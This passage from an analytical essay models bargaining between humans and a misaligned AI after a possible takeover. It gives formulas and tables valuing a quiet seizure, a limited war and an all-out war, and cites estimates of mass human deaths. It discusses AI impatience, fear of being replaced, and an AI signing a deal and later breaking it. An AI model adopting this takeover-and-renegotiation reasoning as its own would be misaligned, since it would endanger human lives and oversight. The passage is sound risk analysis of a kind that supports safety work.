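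A millionth a month is an enormous cost beside a billionth a year, but it is still far too small to matter in a bargain over percentages of the prize. Eight years at that rate would cost the AI about a hundredth of one percent. To change the human share noticeably, a year's delay would have to cost the AI tenths of a percent or more, and only a few kinds of AI fit that description:

- An AI might care only about the near future. If it valued the next 20 years equally and nothing after them, losing one year would cost it 5 percent. If its output would have kept growing 2.6-fold a year until the end, a year's delay would cost it about 60 percent, because the year it loses is in effect the last and largest.
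- An AI might have rivals. Going a few days faster would barely change what all AIs together could obtain, but it could let one of them take a much larger share from the others. An AI that stopped to rebuild its fabs while a competitor's fabs were running could lose most of what it had won.
- An AI might fear losing its position. Systems change quickly, and one that expected its developers or its own successors to replace it within a few years would have little reason to value the distant future, even if its goals extended there.

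Nobody knows which of these descriptions, if any, would fit a misaligned AI. An AI would be patient if its goals had no end date, but nobody deliberately chooses a misaligned system's goals. The arguments that an AI would want as many resources as possible mostly describe a patient one.

### A formula for the value of war

Four quantities give the value of fighting. The AI wins with probability p. After it wins, there is a chance q that it can never recover, for instance because the chips wear out before anyone can rebuild the fabs. If it does recover, it starts T years late and loses a fraction d of the remaining value for each year of delay. Fighting is then worth

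p × (1 − q) × (1 − d)^T

as a share of the prize, and humans can keep at most 1 minus that. Goldstein's formula, in which d was the whole share of the prize that war destroys, has the same form. Here d is a yearly rate, and the whole loss of a victorious AI is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)^T.

With p = 0.95, q = 0.02 and T = 3, a patient AI values war at 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so humans can keep about 7 percent. If a year's delay costs the AI 5 percent, war is worth

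0.95 × 0.98 × 0.95³ = 0.798

and humans can keep about 20 percent. The table gives the most that humans can keep, in percent, for other values of q and d, with p still at 0.95 and T at 3.

| Chance of never recovering (q) | d near zero | d = 0.01 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 18.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.02 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 20.2 | 32.1 |
| 0.10 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 26.7 | 37.7 |

The first 5 percent reflects the AI's chance of losing, and the rest comes from damage. For a patient AI, the delay T drops out of the formula, leaving only q, the chance that the AI never recovers. Estimates of how long a transformer takes to build therefore affect the bargain only through q.

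That chance is not independent of the delay. While the AI rebuilds, surviving humans might revolt, a rival AI might appear, or a machine that nobody can replace might fail. Suppose the AI runs a risk r of losing everything in each year of rebuilding. Then

q = 1 − (1 − r)^T,

and fighting is worth p × [(1 − r)(1 − d)]^T. A risk of 1 percent a year therefore has exactly the same effect on the bargain as a loss of 1 percent a year through impatience. A perfectly patient AI should still want to avoid a long recovery if those years are dangerous.

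The danger is greatest for an AI that has won without gaining complete control. Redwood Research notes that such an AI might kill most people simply because they still posed a slight threat. That would lower the risk of revolt but also remove operators the AI might still need.

The formula leaves out the delay that a deal itself might cause. Humans would probably want time to check the AI's promises, and might limit how quickly it could add computing power. If the deal makes the AI D years late, it will accept a share of no less than

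p × (1 − q) × (1 − d)^(T − D).

In the example with d at 5 percent and a three-year delay from war, a deal that took two years to carry out would reduce the maximum humans could keep from 20 percent to about 12 percent. Slow negotiations with an impatient AI also reduce the advantage that its impatience gives humans. If the AI is patient, the formula gives the same 7 percent as before, because the AI doesn't mind waiting.

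### The three test cases

The formula needs a value of q for each test case. A quiet seizure and a limited war leave most operators at work, so a risk of 1 percent per year of rebuilding seems reasonable. After an all-out war the AI would have fewer operators and less spare equipment, so the guess there is 2 percent a year. Over the delays estimated above, those rates give a q of 0.002 for the quiet seizure, 0.02 for the limited war and 0.15 for the all-out war. Every row uses the same 0.95 chance that the AI wins, so the differences between rows come only from damage.

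| Test case | Delay (T) | Chance of never recovering (q) | Human share, patient AI | Human share, d = 0.01 | Human share, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet seizure | 0.2 years | 0.002 | 5.2 percent | 5.4 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Limited war | 2 years | 0.02 | 6.9 percent | 8.8 percent | 16.0 percent |
| All-out war | 8 years | 0.15 | 19.3 percent | 25.5 percent | 46.4 percent |

For a patient AI, the damage from a quiet seizure is worth 0.2 percentage points to humans, and the damage from a limited war about two points. Only an all-out war gives them much more. The all-out war row is also the least certain, because it multiplies everything else by q, which is a guess. If q were 3 percent, humans would be left with at most 8 percent, and if it were 50 percent, they would be left with more than half.

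p probably differs among the three cases. If nuclear weapons and deliberate denial cut the AI's chance of winning an all-out war to 0.85, humans could keep up to 28 percent in a deal with a patient AI.

When p is the same in every case, an AI free to choose would pick the quiet seizure, and humans could then keep at most 5.2 percent. The damage from an all-out war helps humans in negotiations only if the AI can't be sure of avoiding such a war.

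It probably couldn't be sure. Suppose an attempt at a quiet seizure stays quiet with a probability of 60 percent, turns into a limited war with 30 percent and into an all-out war with 10 percent. A patient AI would value the attempt at

0.6 × 0.948 + 0.3 × 0.931 + 0.1 × 0.8075 = 0.929,

so humans could keep about 7.1 percent. If d were 5 percent, they could keep about 13. For the patient AI, two-thirds of the expected cost of damage comes from the 10 percent chance of an all-out war. An estimate of the damage from the most likely conflict would therefore miss most of what gives humans leverage. Getting the chance of escalation right matters more than improving any figure for a single component.

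### Whether such a deal is worth having

These percentages are the most that humans could get, and an AI that made the final offer could give them far less. Critics have other reasons to doubt the value of such bargains, even when humans negotiate well.

Keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that war damage wouldn't decide whether they survive. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the whole Earth would probably take an AI under a billionth of its resources, and that keeping people alive only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. Even the 0.2 percent that damage adds in a quiet seizure is about two million times the share needed to preserve the Earth. An AI with the slightest wish to spare people could do so without any deal, while an AI that preferred to see them dead would give up very little to get its way.

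People disagree about how likely an AI is to have that slight wish. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 percent, either because it cares a little or because others might reward it for doing so. A commenter on the notes puts the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent and thinks that training that left an AI caring about real people would probably have prevented the takeover.

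Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Some of those deaths would come from the takeover itself, because killing large numbers of people could help the AI win. A faint preference for human survival wouldn't stop an AI from doing that, but a settlement that replaced the fighting would. On this view, the main benefit of a deal is the lives it would save, and the human share of long-run resources comes second.

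People who care mostly about that long-run share will see the same deal differently, because if humans kept 7 percent, the AI would take 93 percent of everything humanity might otherwise have had. Redwood Research expects the future to be much less good after a takeover, even if everybody survived. Still, 7 percent of the resources of many galaxies is far more than humanity has now. Whether the deal would be a disaster or acceptable depends on whether extra resources eventually stop adding much value for people.

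Impatience raises the human share in the formula, but it also makes an AI more dangerous if there is no deal. A patient AI would lose almost nothing by slowing down for a month to keep people alive, but an AI with a d of 5 percent would lose about 0.4 percent of the prize. An AI with a small wish to spare humans might give up a billionth of the prize for them but not 0.4 percent. Rivalry between AIs has the same effect, because each would fear falling behind if it alone slowed down.

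Goldstein's worry about broken promises is more serious if the AI is patient, because a patient AI loses nothing by waiting. Suppose it signs a deal that leaves humans 7 percent, spends ten years building robots and fabs that need no people, and by then could win with a probability of 0.99 and no risk of failing to recover. War would then be worth 0.99 to it, so humans could keep at most 1 percent. Unless the deal also limited what the AI could build, or heavily penalized breaking it, the AI would do best to sign, wait and reopen the terms. The damage a war would do today gives humans leverage only while the AI still depends on what the war would destroy.
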